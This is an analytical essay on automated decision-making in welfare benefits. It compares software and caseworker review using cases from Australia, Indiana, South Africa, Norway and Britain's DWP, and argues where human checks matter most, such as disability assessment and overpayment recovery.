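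A clerk in South Africa could have asked Thandi about the 700 rand but could not have helped her, because the regulations gave nobody the authority to overrule the bank check. He also could not have enlarged the budget. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) reports the campaigners' point that the money for 2024/25 covered about 8 million people, while the government acknowledged that as many as 18.3 million could qualify. The regulations capped total payments at the budgeted amount, so if clerks had approved everyone who was eligible, the money would have run out and people with approved claims would have gone unpaid.

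Indiana offers the strongest argument for restoring the caseworker. Eubanks traces the wrongful refusals mostly to lost papers, missed calls and staff who didn't know the claimant, and a person responsible for the whole file could have dealt with many of these. The call centres had plenty of staff, some of whom were closing cases to meet their targets, but applicants no longer had someone who knew their case and had reason to get it right. Nav's caseworkers, who now resolve single points in cases from a national queue, have described a milder form of the same loss.

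All four schemes also left claimants to suffer the consequences of missing or misleading information. If only 40 of every 100 people contact the agency, as in the Australian pilots, the other 60 face averaging without having responded. Indiana treated a missed phone call as a refusal to cooperate, and South Africa barred the evidence that could have explained a deposit. An agency could reverse this default without hiring more caseworkers, by having its software leave the benefit unchanged until the employer supplied wages for the right weeks. Ben would then never have received a bill. The agency would recover less money, since some people who owed it would not be billed when an employer didn't reply.

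*The Automated Welfare State* reaches a similar conclusion about Australia, where computers had supported benefit decisions for decades. It blames Robodebt on the rush to digitise and on failures of governance, design, ethics and law, and says that "automation as such has not been the issue". That is fair, but it understates automation's role, because the department could never have applied the same rule to so many people by hand.

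### Why scandals give no failure rate

These four schemes are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often automation fails. Four failures would be a rate of 40 per cent among ten automated schemes but 1 per cent among 400, and nobody has a complete list of such schemes. A harmful scheme may also go unnoticed if its victims don't complain.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in fields ranging from public benefits to hiring and credit. The people challenging the decision succeeded in 102 of the 120 cases that had ended, or 85 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how often algorithmic decisions are unlawful, because people tend to sue when they have evidence and a lawyer. Stewart warns that the figures reflect which disputes reach the courts and can be observed there.

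The comparison with caseworkers has the same gap. A caseworker who wrongly refuses 50 people over a career won't prompt a royal commission, even though a thousand such caseworkers would do as much damage as a large software error. To compare the two, researchers would have to recheck random samples of automated and manual decisions on the same benefit, and look for eligible people who didn't apply under each system.

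## Whether agencies should avoid end-to-end automation

Four well-known failures can't show how often automation goes wrong, so an agency that wants a person to act on every claim needs other reasons. There are good reasons, but they fit some decisions much better than others. Agencies' policies also vary.

### What agencies say they do

DWP has sometimes said that a person is involved in every decision. It told Parliament, in a written answer about its use of AI against fraud, that "a human agent always makes final decisions". A spokesperson told Big Issue, a British magazine, that people have always had the final say in claims. The department also assured JUSTICE, a law reform charity, that it made no automated decisions, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*.

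DWP's own staff have described a different practice for Budgeting Loans, interest-free loans for occasional expenses that people can't easily meet from their regular income. In undated slides, Anderton explains that people used to apply on paper and could wait 36 days or longer. DWP's automation unit built a replacement in 12 weeks. People now apply online, robots move the data between the department's old systems, and the borrower accepts the loan with a digital signature. The new process takes five days, and Anderton calls it "fully end-to-end automated processing".

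The slides don't show whether the software can also refuse a loan. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a promise that a person always decides, or with DWP's *Budgeting Loan guide for decision makers, reviewing officers and further reviewing officers*, which in 2018 still classed the loans as discretionary payments for officers to decide.

DWP's current *Personal information charter* makes a narrower promise that the department will not let AI replace a person's judgement in setting or refusing a payment. It also says the department makes solely automated decisions with a significant effect only where the law allows them. Because the first promise covers only AI, an ordinary rule engine could refuse a claim without breaking it.

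Andrew Western, a minister, told Parliament that DWP makes some benefit awards automatically, though without AI (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*). He later added that the department tells claimants when software has made a decision and how to ask for a person to review it (Western, 2026).

Some outsiders doubt that people are as involved as DWP claims. In a letter threatening legal action for the charity Work Rights Centre, Public Law Project (2024) argued that software was probably suspending Universal Credit payments without meaningful human involvement. One of its reasons was that DWP had suspended too many payments for caseworkers to have considered each one properly. DWP maintains that people are involved.

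Nav, by contrast, automates as far as it can. Its lump-sum grant software creates a task for a caseworker only when it cannot continue. Larsson and Haldar report that Nav has invested heavily in digital systems, under national strategies that treat these systems as a way to raise productivity and improve services.

Other promises cover particular decisions. Social Security Scotland uses a caseworker when someone doesn't meet the criteria for an automatic award. DWP told IBTimes UK that staff will always decide the claims it selects for case review. Some agencies therefore have a policy of avoiding end-to-end automation for some decisions, but this is not a general practice.

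### Reasons to keep a person involved

The argument that agencies should generally avoid end-to-end automation has six premises. The first five concern software's errors or the state's obligations to claimants, and the last concerns what a caseworker would do about them.

**Some eligibility conditions need judgement**, such as Norway's rule about "strong welfare reasons" for missing an activity. Officials have to treat people equally and also respond to their circumstances, and Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that there is no objectively right balance between the two.

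But a legislature can replace a vague condition with one that software can test. Norway did something similar in 2016, when it changed how it calculated sickness and family benefits, partly to reduce discretion and allow more digitalisation. The government said benefits would not fall. Larsson and Haldar found no study of whether anyone had lost out, and consider it too optimistic to assume nobody had.

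A fixed condition can be fairer, because a claimant's benefit no longer depends on which caseworker she gets. It can also exclude people the law was meant to help. If a legislature replaces "seriously ill" with "off work for 60 days", a woman who works two mornings a week during chemotherapy no longer qualifies. Lawmakers may accept that result, but they should do so for reasons of social policy, not because a fixed condition is easier to program. If they keep the vague condition, a person has to decide whether each claimant meets it.

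**Registers are incomplete, especially for people with unusual lives.** Norway's child benefit shows this well because its conditions are simple. A parent must live legally in Norway and care for a child under 18, and only one parent can receive the money for each child. Since 1998, software has opened a claim when a newborn enters the national register. Nav notifies the parent before it pays so she can report a mistake, and caseworkers routinely check new claims for irregularities. If nobody objects, payments start the month after the birth.

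Nav nevertheless leaves many families out of this process. A mother has to apply if the register doesn't show her as living in Norway, if her child was born abroad, or if the father has received child benefit for another child. Single parents also have to apply, as they may qualify for a higher rate. In 2019, 36,583 people received the benefit automatically and 16,840 (31.5 per cent) received it after applying. The automatic system probably missed a larger share, because these figures leave out eligible parents who never applied.

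But the same figures also support automation. Software found more than two-thirds of the recipients and left the rest to caseworkers, so an agency with gaps in its registers could set good stop points instead of involving a person in every case.

Larsson and Haldar argue that this arrangement burdens the excluded parents, who wait longer and often have to apply several times to prove that they qualify. They describe a trilemma in which an automatic system can achieve only two of three aims: reaching everyone who is eligible, paying hardly anyone who isn't, and keeping the policy free of the software's requirements. Nav gave up the first. If it dropped its exclusions, it would reach more families but pay some by mistake and have to ask for the money back. Lawmakers could instead take the benefit away from foreign workers. The system would then reach a larger share of eligible families, but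 the policy would be worse.

Their trilemma is based on one benefit, and it is less severe when excluded parents can still apply manually and be paid. Missing information that the software doesn't detect is harder to deal with. In JP 007's thread *A.I. making decisions on benefit claims?* (2023) on the forum rightsnet, a welfare adviser described a letter about her own Winter Fuel Payment. It stated that she lived with nobody else who qualified, although her partner had just become eligible, and that the decision was "based solely on automated processing". Nothing had triggered the software to stop, so it was up to her to ring.

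The software can also be a poor fit for couples even when the records are correct. Drawing on research with couples, Griffiths found in *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* that the rigid way the system assesses entitlement and calculates payments may add to some claimants' administrative work.

**A software error spreads widely before anyone sees it.** The wrong threshold in Amina's country cost 40,000 households money without stopping any claims. Errors can also spread among people. DWP gave its staff flawed guidance on carer's allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid, and pursued some of them for debts. Finding everyone affected will take about two years and a review of 200,000 cases, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

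An error in code can take effect everywhere overnight, whereas an error in guidance takes longer to reach every office, and someone reading it may question it. Still, the carers' case shows that involving staff doesn't prevent a shared mistake if they all follow the same instructions. The risk of a widespread error is a better reason to check the rule before anyone uses it than to have a caseworker approve each result.

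**Claimants cannot afford to wait for a correction.** If software wrongly stops Amina's 570 and the agency takes six weeks to restore it, she may fall behind with her rent. But she would face the same shortfall if her first claim waited six weeks for a caseworker, so her poverty is a reason to decide claims quickly as well as carefully.

The two concerns conflict less once the agency is already paying a claimant. It can keep paying while a caseworker investigates, so the claimant loses no money during the check. This premise therefore supports a human check much more strongly before a benefit stops than before one starts.

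**Someone must be able to give reasons for the decision and answer for it.** British law already assumes this to some extent. The Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that people are responsible for how the computers operate, according to *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* in Counsel magazine. The article suggests that fully automated processes with limited human oversight could breach the Act.

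Software can often give more exact reasons than a person. A rule engine can list every fact and rule behind Amina's 510, while a caseworker may have written only "income checked". A senior official can also be accountable for the engine without having seen her claim, much as a minister is accountable for a department.

A list of rules still can't respond when Amina says the register has her wages wrong. She needs someone who can listen and has the authority to change the decision, but that person doesn't have to be involved before the decision is made. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) explains that someone who disagrees with a Budgeting Loan decision can ask for an internal review and then go to the Independent Case Examiner. That kind of accountability is compatible with end-to-end automation, provided people know about the review and can use it in time.

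The points so far don't establish that a person in the process will catch errors or supply judgement. If software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims and the agency adds a caseworker who approves everything, the 50 mistakes remain and all 1,000 people wait longer.

### Whether the caseworker makes a difference

The last premise depends on how particular staff perform in a particular office, so an agency has to test it. Much of the research, including Green's survey and the Polish studies, is discouraging.

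Conditions at DWP are a further reason for doubt. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) reports a union's claim that understaffing exposes claimants to inappropriate sanctions and poor support. The union has an interest in arguing for more staff, but its account is relevant because DWP offers human decisions as a safeguard.

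Staff also need training to assess AI decisions. Younger (2024), then a DWP minister, wrote to a fellow member of the House of Lords that staff were not given this training, because AI did not replace human judgement. He did say that the department supports staff who use AI tools. But because staff make the final decision, they need to know how the tool goes wrong. AUTO-WELF found that many caseworkers lose expertise in their own field as automation changes their work, which would make errors harder for them to recognise.

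The reply is that people can check well when an agency gives them time, evidence and authority. Second inspectors in laboratory experiments found targets that the first had missed, and a caseworker who opens Lise's health card can see whether the due date is right. An agency can plant errors to measure how well its caseworkers check, but it can't reasonably assume that they check well and then cite their involvement as proof that its decisions are safe.

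Someone might avoid the question by arguing only that a person must be answerable for the decision. On this view, the state owes Amina a person's attention before it refuses her money, even if that person finds no more errors than the software would. Green mentions a philosophical version of this idea, that justice to individuals requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics or context. This would rule out end-to-end automation for such decisions without any data on error rates.

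A duty to give claimants human attention wouldn't justify a token check. A caseworker who approves 600 results in a shift pays no attention to Amina, so she hasn't received what the state owes her. The agency would still have to show that staff read the claims and could decide differently. Few people would insist on such attention for a fixed payment that follows from a child's date of birth. The duty is most plausible where someone asks the state to understand her situation, or where the state proposes to take something from her.

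### The case for full automation

Every human step takes time, and people who claim benefits are usually short of money. The wait for Budgeting Loans fell from 36 days or more to five, a large gain, especially for someone who needs to replace a broken cooker. Part of that gain must have come from abandoning paper, since a caseworker could also decide an online application quickly. But the delay from even a short check adds up across many applications. If a check added three days to each of 1,000 applications and prevented 20 wrong refusals, applicants would wait a combined 150 extra days for each wrong refusal prevented. If 100 of the 1,000 were proposed refusals and caseworkers checked only those, the figure would fall to 15 days.

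Software can also handle a sudden rise in claims. According to DWP's *Intelligent Automation Garage*, one of the department's automations for new Universal Credit claims had processed a million transactions at the start of the pandemic. That page promotes the unit's work and doesn't give an error rate, but no agency could have trained enough caseworkers in a few weeks.

Caseworkers are also inconsistent, as the research on Nav's counsellors showed. Two households with the same income and rent should get the same allowance. A correct rule engine guarantees this, but tired caseworkers may award different amounts. Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, listed accuracy, speed and more staff time for the people who need it most among DWP's reasons for automating decisions. JUSTICE criticised the errors that automation was causing at DWP, but also thought that claimants would benefit if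 the department automated some of its manual processes.

Automatic awards can also reach people who don't apply, whom a caseworker waiting for applications can't help. The 36,583 Norwegians who received child benefit without applying didn't need to know that it existed, fill in a form or speak good Norwegian. But software can act only on what a register contains, and a population register doesn't show that a disability has worsened. In Britain, people missed out on about £3.7 billion in 2024–25 because they hadn't told DWP about a change in their circumstances, often one of this kind.

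Claimants can be worse off with a nominal reviewer than with none. Green argues that human oversight lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's harm onto junior staff who have little control over it. One example is DWP's handling of landlords' requests to deduct rent arrears from a tenant's Universal Credit. A tenant's lawyers said DWP's computer program directed staff to approve such requests automatically, without asking the tenant. A court found the practice unlawful, as News Sniffer's *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful* reports. One of the lawyers said a decision-maker could in theory ignore the program and contact the tenant, but was very unlikely to.

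Human review may also deprive claimants of legal protection. An adviser from the charity Shelter wrote in the rightsnet thread that Universal Credit calculations are largely automatic, but that claimants don't get the right to object to a solely automated decision because a case manager checks the calculations. A court might disagree if the check is superficial. Until one does, claimants whose cases are checked superficially get neither a careful human decision nor the safeguards for solely automated ones.

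These arguments are strongest for awards that depend on plain facts and much weaker where the facts are in dispute, because speed and consistency have little value if the software is using the wrong income.

### Checking the system instead of each case

For an agency that doubts its reviewers, Green's alternative is public approval of the system before the agency uses it. He argues that adding a supervisor doesn't make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, but he doesn't suggest leaving decisions to the software alone.

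Testing would have caught Amina's missing 20 with little effort. Before launch, someone who hadn't written the code could have calculated a few dozen invented claims from the text of the law and compared the results with the software's. The software would have been wrong for every household earning over 1,500. The agency could then have released the software to 1 per cent of claimants and recalculated a sample by hand. If the error had reached that stage, about 400 households would have lost 8,000 in total in the first month, instead of all 40,000 losing 800,000.

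Audits can find patterns that a caseworker reviewing one advance at a time can't see, such as a model referring older people almost three times as often as younger ones. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* describes how criticism from the Public Accounts Committee led DWP to commit to publishing its analysis of bias. Public Law Project welcomed this but wanted more openness about the systems.

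The public also has to know which systems exist. JUSTICE recommended that DWP publish how and when it uses automation in benefit decisions. AUTO-WELF proposes a European register of welfare software that would include partly automated systems operated by caseworkers and simple rule-based programs outside the AI Act, probably including Amina's rule engine. It also recommends that each country have an algorithm ombudsman and that agencies involve caseworkers and claimants in the design, since claimants might point out situations such as a brother sometimes sleeping on the sofa.

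Institutional checks can fail for the same reasons as individual ones. The auditors DWP used to judge the quality of private companies' reports on claimants' health were on secondment from those same companies (Disability News Service, *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation about sub-standard assessment*, 2026). They may have done honest work, but an outsider has little reason to rely on it. Public approval can also become a formality if officials publish a long document that nobody has the expertise to challenge.

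The bigger limitation is that a well-tested system can still be wrong about one person. An audit of the rule engine would not show whether a claimant's brother lives with her, for example. Agencies therefore need institutional oversight of every system, and individual checks on decisions where facts or judgements about the claimant could change the result.

### A flat payment to everyone on a register

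Suppose a government pays 200 to every adult in the population register to help with heating costs. The amount is fixed and no judgment is needed, so a caseworker could only confirm that each name is on the list. Checking a million payments at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours. If 100 payments were wrong and the checks caught them all, that would be about 167 hours per error.

The register would certainly omit some people, such as a man who has just left prison or a woman whose registration was never completed. Norway's excluded parents have this problem. A caseworker who checks every payment won't find the missing people, because the software creates no payment for her to check. They need a way to apply and someone to handle the application, which is a much better use of staff time than checking every payment. The government should also test the software beforehand and recheck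 a small sample of payments.

The argument against end-to-end automation does not hold for the payments themselves. The agency should make them automatically and employ people to handle the claims that the register misses.

### A disability award

A disability benefit often depends on how an illness affects someone's daily life. Two people with the same diagnosis may need very different amounts of help, and someone who cooks for herself on Monday may be unable to get out of bed on Tuesday. A form can record that she "can prepare a meal" without showing that it takes her two hours and leaves her exhausted. There is therefore a strong case for having a person weigh the evidence.

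Requiring a human decision doesn't ensure good judgement. A House of Commons committee found DWP's service particularly poor for disability claimants, and the department's arrangements for auditing assessment reports give little reassurance. An agency that insists on a human decision needs to find out whether different assessors reach the same result from the same evidence, and how often tribunals or independent experts disagree with them.

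Software can still register the claim, fetch medical records with the claimant's permission and calculate the payment once a person has assessed her level of need. It can also make some awards alone. If the law entitles anyone with a doctor's certificate of terminal illness to the highest rate, a dying person gains nothing by waiting for a caseworker to agree. But a person should consider the claimant's own account of her life before the agency refuses a claim, because a refusal means that her account was not enough.

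The argument therefore holds for assessing disability, but not for every decision about a disability benefit.

### Recovering an overpayment

When an agency reclaims an overpayment, nearly all the reasons for involving a person apply. The records may be wrong, the claimant may no longer have her payslips, and one faulty rule can create thousands of debts. If the law makes it relevant, someone also has to decide whether she could have known she was being overpaid and how much she can afford to repay.

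Delay is a reason to automate awards, because the claimant is waiting for money, but not recoveries, where the agency is waiting and can afford to. Suppose the wage register shows that Amina earned 2,100 a month for a year in which she reported 1,800. At the higher wage, her monthly allowance should have been 510 instead of 570, so the software calculates a debt of 720. If a caseworker takes a month to check with the employer, the agency gets its 720 a month later. If the software demands the money at once and the register is wrong, Amina has to find 720 that she doesn't owe, or prove the error with documents she may no longer have.

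The caseworker must be able to obtain evidence and cancel the debt. She would offer no protection if she only confirmed that the software had subtracted 510 from 570 correctly. She also needs sound guidance, as DWP's wrongful pursuit of carers shows, so a second person should check the rule for calculating debts before anyone applies it.

Checking every case would be expensive. Overpayments in Britain came to £9.5 billion in 2024–25, and investigating a small one might cost more than the agency recovered. An agency could reasonably write off debts smaller than the cost of a proper check. It could also let software recover a payment that the bank sent twice by mistake, because the agency's own records prove the error, as long as the claimant has time to object first. But where the debt depends on someone's past income or household, a caseworker should establish the facts before the agency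 demands any money.
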